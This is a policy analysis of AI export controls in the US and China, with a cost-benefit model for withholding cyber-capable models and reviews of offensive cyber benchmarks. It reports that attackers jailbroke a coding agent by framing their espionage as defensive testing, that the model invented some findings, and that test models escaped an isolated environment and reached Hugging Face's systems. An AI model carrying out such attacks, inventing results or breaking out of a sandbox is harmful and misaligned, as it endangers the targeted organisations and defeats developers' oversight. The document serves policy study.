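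The strongest argument for a statute is that it would treat developers equally. Semafor reported concerns in the industry that firms outside the August briefings might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. Under Kessler's warning, these firms also risk BIS action for not following a pathway they have never seen. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for enforceable AI rules, argued in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that the rulebook doesn't work if only tech companies know what's in it.

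Conner argues that secrecy also makes favoritism hard for outsiders to detect. He imagines an administration approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or holding back one company's model while clearing a rival's. He has no evidence that either has happened.

Some secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry the government. But nothing in the order prevents officials from keeping the questions classified while publishing which kinds of models the tests cover, who makes the decision and how long it takes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith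 rather than verifiable evidence".

There is also disagreement about which part of the government should decide. Trahan told Fortune that AI governance belongs in civilian hands, but under the order, the NSA, which is part of the military, decides which models are covered. Giving the NSA this role is defensible while the main worry is hacking, because few civilian agencies know as much about hacking. It would make less sense if the review grew to cover the other national security risks that the framework reportedly includes.

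Amodei supported a legal power to block releases before the government used one against Anthropic. HSF Kramer recounts that he called for such regulation shortly before the company launched Fable 5. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". Those conditions would protect developers against favoritism, but they would also have helped Anthropic in June, so the company had its own reasons to want them.

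Anthropic's lobbying has raised doubts about how much power it wants the government to have to block releases. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. If Hashim is right, Anthropic would accept a weaker law than Amodei's public support for a blocking power suggests.

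Any of these powers would depend on people who can test models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) writes that a proposed release gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It adds that the government, with only about five frontier laboratories to assess, could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The government would still need enough staff to keep up with every release.

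A new statute would not automatically end the use of private letters. If Congress created a regulator but left BIS's existing powers alone, a model could pass the public review and become subject to an is-informed letter days later. The Center for American Progress wants its proposed protections to apply "regardless of the authority used", which would cover that case.

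## China's export controls on AI models

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published technical thresholds for when exporting an AI model requires permission. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had included no such thresholds. The ministries' Announcement No. 48 proposes 40 additions to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export (prohibited) or may export only with a license (restricted). Of the additions, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

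The catalogue has existed since 2001 and covered some AI before the 2026 draft. In August 2020, while the first Trump administration was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the ministries added technology for personalized recommendations. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to sell TikTok's algorithm. The 2026 draft extends the catalogue to large language models, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) and the computing clusters that developers use for training.

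### The draft list and the registration rule

The ministries took comments on the draft until November 15 but gave no date for a final version, which may change the thresholds. Until a final version takes effect, no company needs a license under the new entries.

However, companies have had to register some exports since October 16. According to the commerce ministry's answers in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a company must judge for itself whether its technology is on the draft list and, if so, register on a government platform before exporting it. It must register if it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or lets a foreign party become its owner or controller. The rule also covers exports already under way, and the ministry can add other cases.

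The inclusion of changes in control reflects a recent dispute. Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and that December Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. China's state planning agency ordered the parties to undo the deal in April 2026. In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, Rong (2026) credits the case with pushing Beijing toward formal export rules for AI. Under the registration rule, the ministry should learn of a similar sale in advance.

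Registration is not a license, and the ministry has not set out grounds for refusing it. The ministry says it wants to find out what technology companies plan to export and to guard against possible risks. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics, cited in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), says the rule applied immediately, even to exports under way, but that export control does not mean a ban in most cases.

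### The thresholds

Rong reports three technical tests for large models. A model's core technology is restricted if the model meets any one of them:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights.
- Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The computing threshold is the same as in 4E091, the American entry for model weights, which BIS removed in November without ever enforcing it. BIS used computing alone, while the Chinese ministries also use size and rank, so their controls cover models trained with less computing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters, below the size threshold, but Rong places it in the global top ten.

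A developer can calculate a model's size and computing needs before training starts, but not its rank, which depends on the choice of ranking and on what competitors release. If a rival withdrew a leading model, as Anthropic did in June, a Chinese model in eleventh place could move up to tenth and become restricted without having changed.

The draft would also prohibit the export of models trained on "core data", a Chinese legal category for the data most important to national security, and restrict the export of models trained on "important data", a broader category.

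The tests for agents are more detailed. One covers agents that can break a task into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of the steps. Another covers agents that can work with at least 200 outside tools, choose the right one 90% of the time, and succeed 90% of the time when combining three or more. These percentages mean little without a standard set of tasks, since almost any agent can complete 90% of the steps if they are easy enough. Rong expects that workplace agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai could be restricted if the companies transfer them abroad or install them there.

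The draft also restricts technology used to build and run AI systems. A Chinese company would need a license to export a complete plan for a data center with 10,000 or more AI chips to the Middle East, or to give a foreign customer the source code of the software that manages a cluster of that size. It would also need a license to sell designs for some advanced chips. The draft does not cover finished chips, because the ministry excludes products made with the listed technologies.

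### Whether publishing weights is an export

Kimi K3, the open-weight model that Moonshot AI announced in July, has more than 2 trillion parameters, so it exceeds the size threshold regardless of how much computing its training took. But the ministry excludes technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Moonshot has published the weights, so the new controls would not apply to the published version of Kimi K3.

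If Moonshot finishes a successor of the same size after the final catalogue takes effect and wants to publish its weights too, it would have to file first, and could then expect permission. The ministry treats the open-source release of AI technology as an export, but one that qualifies for an automatic license. It says a company can in effect export as soon as it files.

The registration rule seems to apply to such a release even before the catalogue is final, because an open-source license lets anyone use the model, including people abroad. Developers appear to interpret the rule this way. On October 22, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). The article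 calls this an approval, although the rule requires only registration. Open releases have also continued, and the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were public by October 22, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

American law lets a developer publish weights without filing anything first, while a Chinese developer has to notify the government. Beijing could use that notice to stop a release if it decided that licenses for open-source models should no longer be automatic.

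The draft treats closed models differently depending on where their weights go. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also has more than 2 trillion parameters, but the public-domain exemption does not cover it because Baidu has not published its weights.

| How a model above the thresholds reaches foreigners | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Over the internet, through an app, website or API | Not an export of the model |
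| As a lightweight version on a user's own device | Not an export of the model |
| As weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| As newly published weights | Export with an automatic license |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Export that can get an automatic license |
| On a foreign customer's servers | Export that needs an ordinary license |

An engineer in Toronto could therefore use ERNIE 5.0 over the internet without Baidu needing a license. If a Canadian bank wanted a copy of the model on its own servers, Baidu would have to apply for a license.

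The draft makes a copy of the weights on one bank's servers harder to export than a copy anyone can download, which is odd if the aim is to prevent misuse, because the downloadable copy is much more dangerous. Wanting to keep technology in China doesn't explain the difference either, since foreign competitors can study published weights. The ministry's explanation is that it wants to support open-source development, and it also has a commercial reason to do so. In *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, Hogue-Spears calls open weights China's most successful strategy for distributing its AI worldwide, especially in poorer countries.

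The October draft omits two stricter controls that some observers had expected. In July, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had talked to companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. That month, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *How the US and China Can Step Back* that China was moving toward requiring its most capable models to be closed and available only to approved users.

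### How much of this is about hacking

The ministry put misuse first when it explained the AI entries. Its main example was AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, which writes an attack program and keeps altering it, for instance to avoid detection. The ministry warned that attackers could use this technology against critical infrastructure, defense and government systems, and that it could endanger national security if criminals or other non-state groups obtained it. The draft would prohibit all exports of the technology.

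The draft would only restrict AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, so a company could still export it with a license. It is sensible to treat this differently from malicious code that rewrites itself, because defenders also need to find flaws, while far fewer people have a legitimate need for such code. Anthropic draws a similar line in its rules for Fable 5.

The scope of the vulnerability entry is less clear, and the ministry's public explanation doesn't settle it. Many general-purpose models can find security holes, as the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 did in Anthropic's comparison. If the entry covers any model with this ability, it would restrict many models well below the size and computing thresholds. If it covers only specialized tools, a general-purpose model that excels at hacking could remain unrestricted unless it met one of the other tests.

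Misuse is a much weaker explanation for the rest of the list. Designs for memory chips and methods for connecting 10,000 processors have little to do with hacking, and a model with 2 trillion parameters is not necessarily better at hacking than a smaller one. Most of these entries make more sense as a way to keep advanced technology in China. The ministry did not give that as a reason for the AI entries, but analysts quoted by the state-affiliated Global Times said the catalogue was needed partly to prevent the "outflow of core technologies". Rong describes the listed technologies as core national assets and says the controls strengthen China's position in international talks on AI.

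Beijing's worry about hacking may still be sincere. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the abilities of models like Mythos had alarmed Beijing, but describes the controls as only "partly" intended to prevent misuse. That seems right, because misuse is a good explanation for the two cyber entries the ministry named but not for most of the other 21 AI entries.

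### Comparison with the American order

China's draft applies to model weights, even when the developer is about to give them away, but not to hosted use. The US Commerce Department did nearly the opposite in June, when it required a license for foreigners to use two hosted models. It has no export-control power over weights that a developer has already published.

China's approach avoids the main legal dispute over the June order. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology leaves China, so officials don't have to argue that a model's answer to a prompt is an export of the model. Unlike the American rule on deemed exports, the test also seems not to cover a foreign engineer who works with a model's weights inside China.

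But the Chinese draft does little to stop the misuse that worried Commerce. Under the export catalogue, a foreign intelligence officer could still open an account with a Chinese provider and ask its hosted model to look for vulnerabilities in a power company's software. The provider could monitor the account and close it, which it could not do if the officer had his own copy of the weights. A government concerned mainly about losing control of its technology therefore has a reason to restrict copies but not hosted access.

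China's draft also defines what it controls more clearly than Lutnick's letter did. Baidu can tell from a model's parameter count whether it needs a license, but the letter included no similar test for Anthropic's competitors. The Chinese ministries say they consulted major companies and industry groups before publishing the draft, and they then gave the public 30 days to comment, whereas Lutnick gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply.

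Hogue-Spears had drawn a similar contrast before the draft appeared: "China publishes its gate. Washington preserves its legal deniability." He was writing about different Chinese rules, in force since 2023, which require many providers of public AI services to pass a government security assessment and file their algorithms before launch. Those rules also impose political censorship that American companies would refuse, so publishing them in advance doesn't make them fair.

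The Chinese export rules also give officials considerable discretion to decide which models count as the world's top ten and to require registration in unlisted cases. Before publishing anything, Chinese officials privately discussed tighter limits with companies, much as American officials did with Anthropic and OpenAI. The registration rule took effect the day the ministries announced it, with no more warning than Anthropic had. The immediate burden was much lighter, however, because Chinese companies had to register certain transfers but could keep serving foreign users online.

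## Whether withholding a model reduces cyberattacks

A control on an AI model can prevent cyberattacks only if attackers can't get the same help elsewhere. It can also make attacks easier, because the people who find and fix security holes lose the model too. The control therefore helps overall if it denies attackers enough extra help, for long enough, to outweigh what defenders lose in the meantime.

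### A test of costs and benefits

A rough version of this comparison needs five quantities:

- *b*, the share of attackers whom the control actually blocks
- *u*, the monthly harm that attackers could do with the model but not with other available tools
- *T*, the number of months the control lasts
- *L*, the number of months until attackers can use a comparable substitute
- *d*, the defensive value lost each month

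The control prevents *b* × *u* × min(*T*, *L*) of harm and imposes a loss of *d* × *T* on defenders. The first formula uses the smaller of *T* and *L* because the control prevents no further harm once attackers have a substitute. Defenders' losses continue until the control ends.

The numbers in this table are invented and only illustrate the test. In this example, the control blocks half of attackers (*b* = 0.5), defenders lose 2 units a month (*d* = 2), and a substitute arrives after 7 months (*L* = 7).

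| Monthly uplift (*u*) | Length of control (*T*) | Harm prevented | Defensive value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 months | 30 | 12 |
| 1 | 6 months | 3 | 12 |
| 10 | 20 months | 35 | 40 |

A six-month control makes sense if the model gives attackers a lot of new help, and is a mistake if it gives them little. The 20-month control prevents no further harm after month seven but continues to harm defenders for another 13 months. A control lasting 17.5 months would prevent as much harm as it causes.

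A control that ends before a substitute arrives is worthwhile if *b* × *u* is greater than *d*, however long it lasts, because its length affects the gain and the loss equally. The June order lasted 18 days, or about 0.6 months. With the same *b* and *d* as in the table, it would have been worthwhile only if *u* was above 4 and attackers did not already have a substitute.

The test leaves out two things that affect its result. Substitutes improve gradually, so the harm a control prevents shrinks over months instead of vanishing on one day. Defenders can also use an open-weight substitute, which should reduce their losses after it arrives. Many American defenders would probably do so, since the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy.

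### What models add to an attack

The clearest real case of attackers using a hosted model predates Mythos. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, which it disclosed that November and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the operators built a framework around Anthropic's coding agent and convinced the model that it was doing defensive security tests. The model then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, scouting networks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, collecting login details, moving between machines and sorting the stolen data. Michael Aaron Cody (2026) reports in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that humans stepped in only four to six times per cycle.

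The group attacked about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical firms and government bodies, but broke into only a small number. Its tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source. The model's output included exaggerated and made-up findings, so the operators had to check it.

This campaign is good evidence that skilled attackers want hosted models and can jailbreak them. It is weaker evidence that *u* is large, because a state-backed group already has hackers and the model mainly let it attack more targets at once. Nobody has shown which of the successful break-ins the group would have managed without AI.

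Cody argues that no export control could have prevented the attacks on thirty organizations, because a provider can't tell from a single prompt whether its author is attacking or defending. He is right about single prompts, but providers can look at many prompts together. Those organizations were in different industries and are unlikely to have all hired the same unknown security tester in the same weeks, and Anthropic did catch the attackers.

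Models have improved a lot since then. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that in 18 months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack to completing more than half of it, with a full attempt costing about £65. It also found that the models' attacks tended to be fairly easy to detect. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and that AI does not yet get attackers into organizations with sound basic security.

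The June order concerned stronger models, and Epoch AI's review helps estimate how much they added. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in past progress, but an attacker in June would have compared it with GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI puts about three months ahead. The difference of about four months is closer to what *u* is meant to measure. This estimate is rough because the 90% confidence intervals for the two models overlap (3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5).

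Epoch AI explains why some people thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Testers had run several benchmarks on an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and other benchmarks were too easy to separate the models. The version Anthropic gave its partners was much better than GPT-5.5 on harder tests of exploit development.

Epoch AI also lists scores on a benchmark from the security research firm Irregular that simulates complete attacks. Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. An attacker with unrestricted access to Mythos 5 would therefore have succeeded about twice as often in these simulations as one with Opus 4.8.

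The added help is less certain for finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI cites a report from the startup AISLE that certain small open models could spot some of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognizing a known flaw may be easier than discovering it, but Epoch AI also concludes that earlier models were very good at finding vulnerabilities.

These scores measure skill, and nobody has published a good estimate of how much harm the extra skill would cause. James Lewis of CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, argues that officials overstated the risk and that effective export controls depend on real evidence. He says that missiles and chemical weapons have caused demonstrable harm and that AI has no comparable examples, though the 2025 campaign is a modest one. He is more persuasive when he says that if the government had secret evidence about Mythos, it should have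 released some of it.

IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) takes the opposite view, that policymakers should treat Mythos as a national security risk requiring urgent action. Both views could be right about different versions of the model. Unrestricted access to Mythos 5 would probably have really helped attackers, but the public had only Fable 5, whose classifiers blocked the most dangerous requests. So in June, *u* was the harm attackers could do with whatever got past those classifiers. The technique Amazon's researchers found probably released little or nothing new, and no public evidence suggests anyone had a universal jailbreak.

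### How soon substitutes arrive

The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates *L* by matching an open-weight model to an older closed model that performs similarly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models performed like leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released from January to September 2025.

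The narrower gap comes mostly from GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, four days into the June order. AISI gave the model 70 short tasks in skills such as reverse engineering, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. CAISI (2026) reached the same conclusion in its own assessment. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it used few simulations.

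Anthropic released Opus 4.5 after it detected the Chinese espionage campaign, so attackers could probably run a similar campaign today with a downloaded model, and withholding a hosted model of that level would prevent very little.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2. British and American government testers jointly examined K3 before its weights were public, and they used two main tests in their July 23 assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

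One was ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark with 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The tester tells the model about a vulnerability, and the model has to turn it into a working exploit. It earns partial credit for milestones, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome. The other was the 32-step simulated corporate network that AISI had used to test Mythos Preview in April.

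| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed on the simulated network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Shen (2026) reports the average for American models on ExploitBench in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The Decoder reports GLM-5.2's result of zero in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

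Kimi K3 took over the whole simulated network in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if someone gave it initial access to their networks.

At that point, Kimi K3 was not a full substitute for Mythos 5. It produced no reliable browser exploit on any of these 41 tasks. On the simulated network, it averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 that AISI had recorded for Opus 4.6, a model about five months older.

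The assessment has several weaknesses, most of which the testers point out themselves:

- They turned off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full abilities. The public versions would have refused some of the work, so the gap between what an ordinary attacker could get from each model was smaller than the table suggests.
- Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone, and all of its tasks involve one piece of software.
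- The simulated network had the same weaknesses as in April, including the lack of active defenders, and contained a deliberate path for the attack.
- Ten attempts are too few for a precise success rate. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can now retrain the model for hacking, which could make it more dangerous than the version the testers used.

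### Later open-weight models

AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match the sudden jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. By autumn, open-weight models had come much closer to matching it.

In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but delayed publishing the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic reported in September that in its tests GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), which does not specify the version of Mythos. The article also reports that Irregular found a much larger gap in longer attacks. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios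 at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate test that was not identical. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American models.

Moonshot followed in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro and published its weights in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models performed about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security measures. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed AISI's hardest simulation, and AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

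Moonshot said it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive abilities before releasing it, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). If it did, the reduced version still matched Mythos 5 on these tests.

*L* therefore depends on the attacker's task. Other public models could already find the flaws in Amazon's report in June, so *L* was zero for that task. For writing exploits, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos within two or three months of the order, if Anthropic's test is representative. For taking over a simulated network, attackers had to wait about five months for Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. If the invented example used five months instead of seven, the control would break even at 12.5 months instead of 17.5.

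Closed models can also be substitutes. Cody argues that the June order did little for security because GPT-5.5 stayed available, and he notes that GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step network in one of ten attempts. But it was a partial substitute at best, because it was weaker than Mythos Preview at exploits and attackers would have had to get past OpenAI's safeguards to use it for hacking.

In a June post for Luta Security, Moussouris predicted that many foreign and open-weight systems would match Fable and Mythos "within months". AISI's December result mostly supports her, though it involves one such model rather than many. Her prediction is a strong objection to a long control but a weaker one to an 18-day control, because almost any substitute that wasn't available on June 12 would have arrived too late to matter.

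### What defenders lose

The security professionals' open letter is the best-known argument that *d* is large. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organized it, and signers included executives at Adobe, Zoom and the security company Sophos. The letter had nearly 150 signatures by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) quotes the letter's claim that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it.

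The signers know what security teams need, but they did not measure how much those teams lost without Fable 5. Their claim that defenders were harmed also partly conflicts with their claim that GPT-5.5, older Claude models and Chinese models could do what had worried the government. The latter implies that attackers gained little from Fable 5, but also that defenders lost little, since they could have switched to the same models. The letter even described Fable 5's strict guardrails as a "source of humor in the cyber community on launch day".

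The argument is much stronger for Mythos 5. Only approved users were supposed to have it, and they used it without cybersecurity classifiers. Stamos told Axios that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack, and that nobody could hand Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel and ask for every security bug. If he is right, withdrawing Mythos 5 took an unusually good tool from vetted defenders and protected mainly against misuse of their accounts.

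Before the shutdown, defenders in Project Glasswing had used Mythos-class models to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Cody. Epoch AI collected reports from several partners. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, reported that the model could combine several minor bugs into a serious exploit, which helped Cloudflare's staff decide which minor bugs to fix first.

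The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system) in less than three weeks, about as long as the June order lasted. But the company was describing OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's, so it could presumably have continued much of this work during the shutdown.

Epoch AI thinks the main advantage of Mythos Preview for defenders may be that it raises fewer false alarms. The model is good at writing exploits, so it can check whether a suspected flaw is real before a person spends time on it. This makes it hard to remove only the dangerous abilities, since writing exploits is useful to both attackers and defenders.

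The value of finding more flaws also depends on whether anyone can fix them. In a May letter published by Rep. Latta's office (2026), members of Congress warned the national cyber director that AI was finding vulnerabilities at a scale existing processes "are not equipped to handle". A team with 500 unfixed flaws loses little if it can't search for new ones for three weeks, but it loses more if it was using the model to write and test fixes.

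A control could also do harm after it ends. Security experts told Axios that developers who fear punishment might strip out abilities that defenders need. American developers have generally not done this so far. In November, for example, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and invited security organizations to apply for access. But the widened classifier on Fable 5 is a small example of what the experts feared, because it blocks more harmless coding requests.

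The public evidence suggests that *d* was small for Fable 5, because it was new and had good substitutes, and larger for Mythos 5. Since *u* also appears to have been close to zero for the June order, the order probably harmed defenders more than attackers, although neither effect was likely to be large in 18 days.

### The earlier control on intrusion software

Governments had already tried to keep hacking tools from attackers without hurting defenders. In 2013, the 41 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control the systems that command and deliver "intrusion software", along with the technology for developing it. The official history is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021).

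When the bureau proposed American rules in May 2015, it received almost 300 comments raising substantial concerns. Many commenters said the controls were broader than the governments had intended and misdescribed the tools they targeted. Many also said that companies would need licenses for much legitimate security work. The most serious complaint was that controlling the technology for developing intrusion software could cripple research.

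Suppose a researcher in Ohio discovers a flaw in a German company's router and writes an explanation of how an attacker could use it, to prove that the flaw is real. That explanation might count as technology for developing intrusion software, so she might need a license before she could warn the company. A criminal who found the same flaw would exploit it without applying for a license.

The United States did not adopt the proposed rule and negotiated changes with the other countries in 2016 and 2017. The countries narrowed the description of the controlled tools to systems for "command and control". They also excluded technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks, and products that only deliver basic software updates.

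The bureau adopted the revised controls in October 2021, with effect from January 2022, and created a broad exemption called License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE. Companies can use ACE to send controlled security tools to most countries without applying for a license. The main limits depend on the customer and the purpose:

- ACE does not cover exports to a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea.
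- It generally excludes government customers in a longer list of countries, including China and Russia.
- It excludes many private customers in some of those countries, but not when the purpose is to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack.
- An exporter can't use it if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without the owner's permission.

The bureau checked related categories of goods to see how often companies would still need a license. It counted 980 shipments in 2020, worth about $39 million. Only 120 of them, worth less than $2 million, went to countries where private customers could not generally use ACE.

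An exemption like this would have made the June order much less burdensome for defenders, while still requiring Russian military intelligence to get a license. A security engineer at a Canadian bank could have kept using Fable 5 without a license. A foreign engineer at an American company could have too, because ACE's limits on private customers don't apply to deemed exports.

However, ACE works because a company that sells penetration testing tools usually knows who its customers are. Anthropic did not know who most of Fable 5's users were. A similar exemption for AI models would work better for organizations that apply for access than for anonymous subscribers.

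A control on a particular model would also be obsolete long before governments had negotiated its exemptions. The American rules took effect more than eight years after the 2013 agreement, while the substitutes for Mythos 5 arrived in about five months.

### Buying time to patch

A short control could still be valuable if defenders use the time well. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders with the best models can act before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an industry open letter from OpenAI, also refers to a "limited window" for strengthening defenses. The administration official who defended the June order to Axios made a version of this argument.

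A control also prevents the most harm in its first months because defenders patch flaws over time. The basic test treats *u* as constant, but a model is most useful to attackers when it is new and can find many flaws that nobody has fixed. Suppose *u* starts at 10 and falls by 1 each month as defenders make repairs. If *b* is 0.5, the control prevents 5 units of harm in the first month but only 2 in the seventh, which equals the harm it does to defenders. On these invented numbers, the government should lift the control after six or seven months even if no substitute has arrived.

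Withholding a model helps only if defenders can use it while attackers can't. A shutdown for everyone wastes much of the time gained, because defenders have to wait too. Anthropic had already used such time better with Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders two months with Mythos Preview before Fable 5 came out. IAPS calls this differential access, and the members of Congress who wrote in May wanted the government to expand it for trusted defenders.

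Differential access, which lets vetted defenders keep using the model, improves the result by reducing *d*. In the second row of the table, a six-month control on a model with low uplift prevented 3 units of harm and caused 12. If differential access cut *d* from 2 to 0.5, the control would cause only 3 units and break even. Lutnick's June 26 exemption for approved institutions was a step toward differential access, two weeks after the order had cut off the same kind of user from Mythos 5.

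Supporters can also point out that many attackers can't run a large model themselves, so a published model doesn't immediately replace a hosted one for them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips, far more than a teenager or a small criminal gang is likely to own.

But they can rent access to an open-weight model from a host at a low price. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A host could watch for misuse, as Anthropic does, but an attacker would look for one that doesn't. The need for hardware therefore delays the least capable attackers and makes some of them easier to catch, but it probably doesn't extend *L* by much for a criminal group with a few thousand dollars.

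State intelligence agencies are even harder to hold back. They can buy chips, train their own models and hire experts. Lewis says that at least four other countries have hacking abilities equal or close to those of the United States, and that China recently announced two or three programs with effects like those of Mythos. If that is true, a control aimed at foreign military intelligence would have the least effect on the most dangerous groups.

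### Attackers and accidents that a control misses

The June license requirement did not cover American citizens and permanent residents. If Anthropic had been able to tell which users were exempt, a criminal in Texas could have kept using Fable 5 while a hospital's security team in Toronto lost it. Anthropic's worldwide shutdown closed this gap but also took the model from every legitimate American user. A control based on nationality has a lower *b* than a complete shutdown and does not necessarily have a better ratio of *b* to *d*.

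Attackers can also use someone else's account, either by stealing a password or by paying an American to open one. In 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used its models despite the company's ban on use from within China. Approved organizations are attractive targets because their accounts may come with fewer safeguards. If 100 institutions each gave 50 people access to Mythos 5, an attacker would have 5,000 accounts to try. Providers can reduce this risk with security keys, usage limits and monitoring, none of which depends on the user's nationality.

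Export controls would also not have prevented one of the summer's most serious incidents, which involved no malicious user. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment it thought was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that OpenAI was testing the models with reduced safeguards. The models obtained login credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached Hugging Face's production systems. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face fended off the intrusion with help from open-weight models. Meta later reported that its AI had also hacked another company.

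Woodward and Rogoyski blame OpenAI's decision to reduce the safeguards without properly isolating the models, and reject the idea that the models had "gone rogue". OpenAI had not exported anything or given a foreign customer access, so a license requirement for foreign users would not have applied. A rule to prevent such accidents would have to cover what developers do with a model in their own laboratories, including before release.

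## Whether controls move users and releases elsewhere

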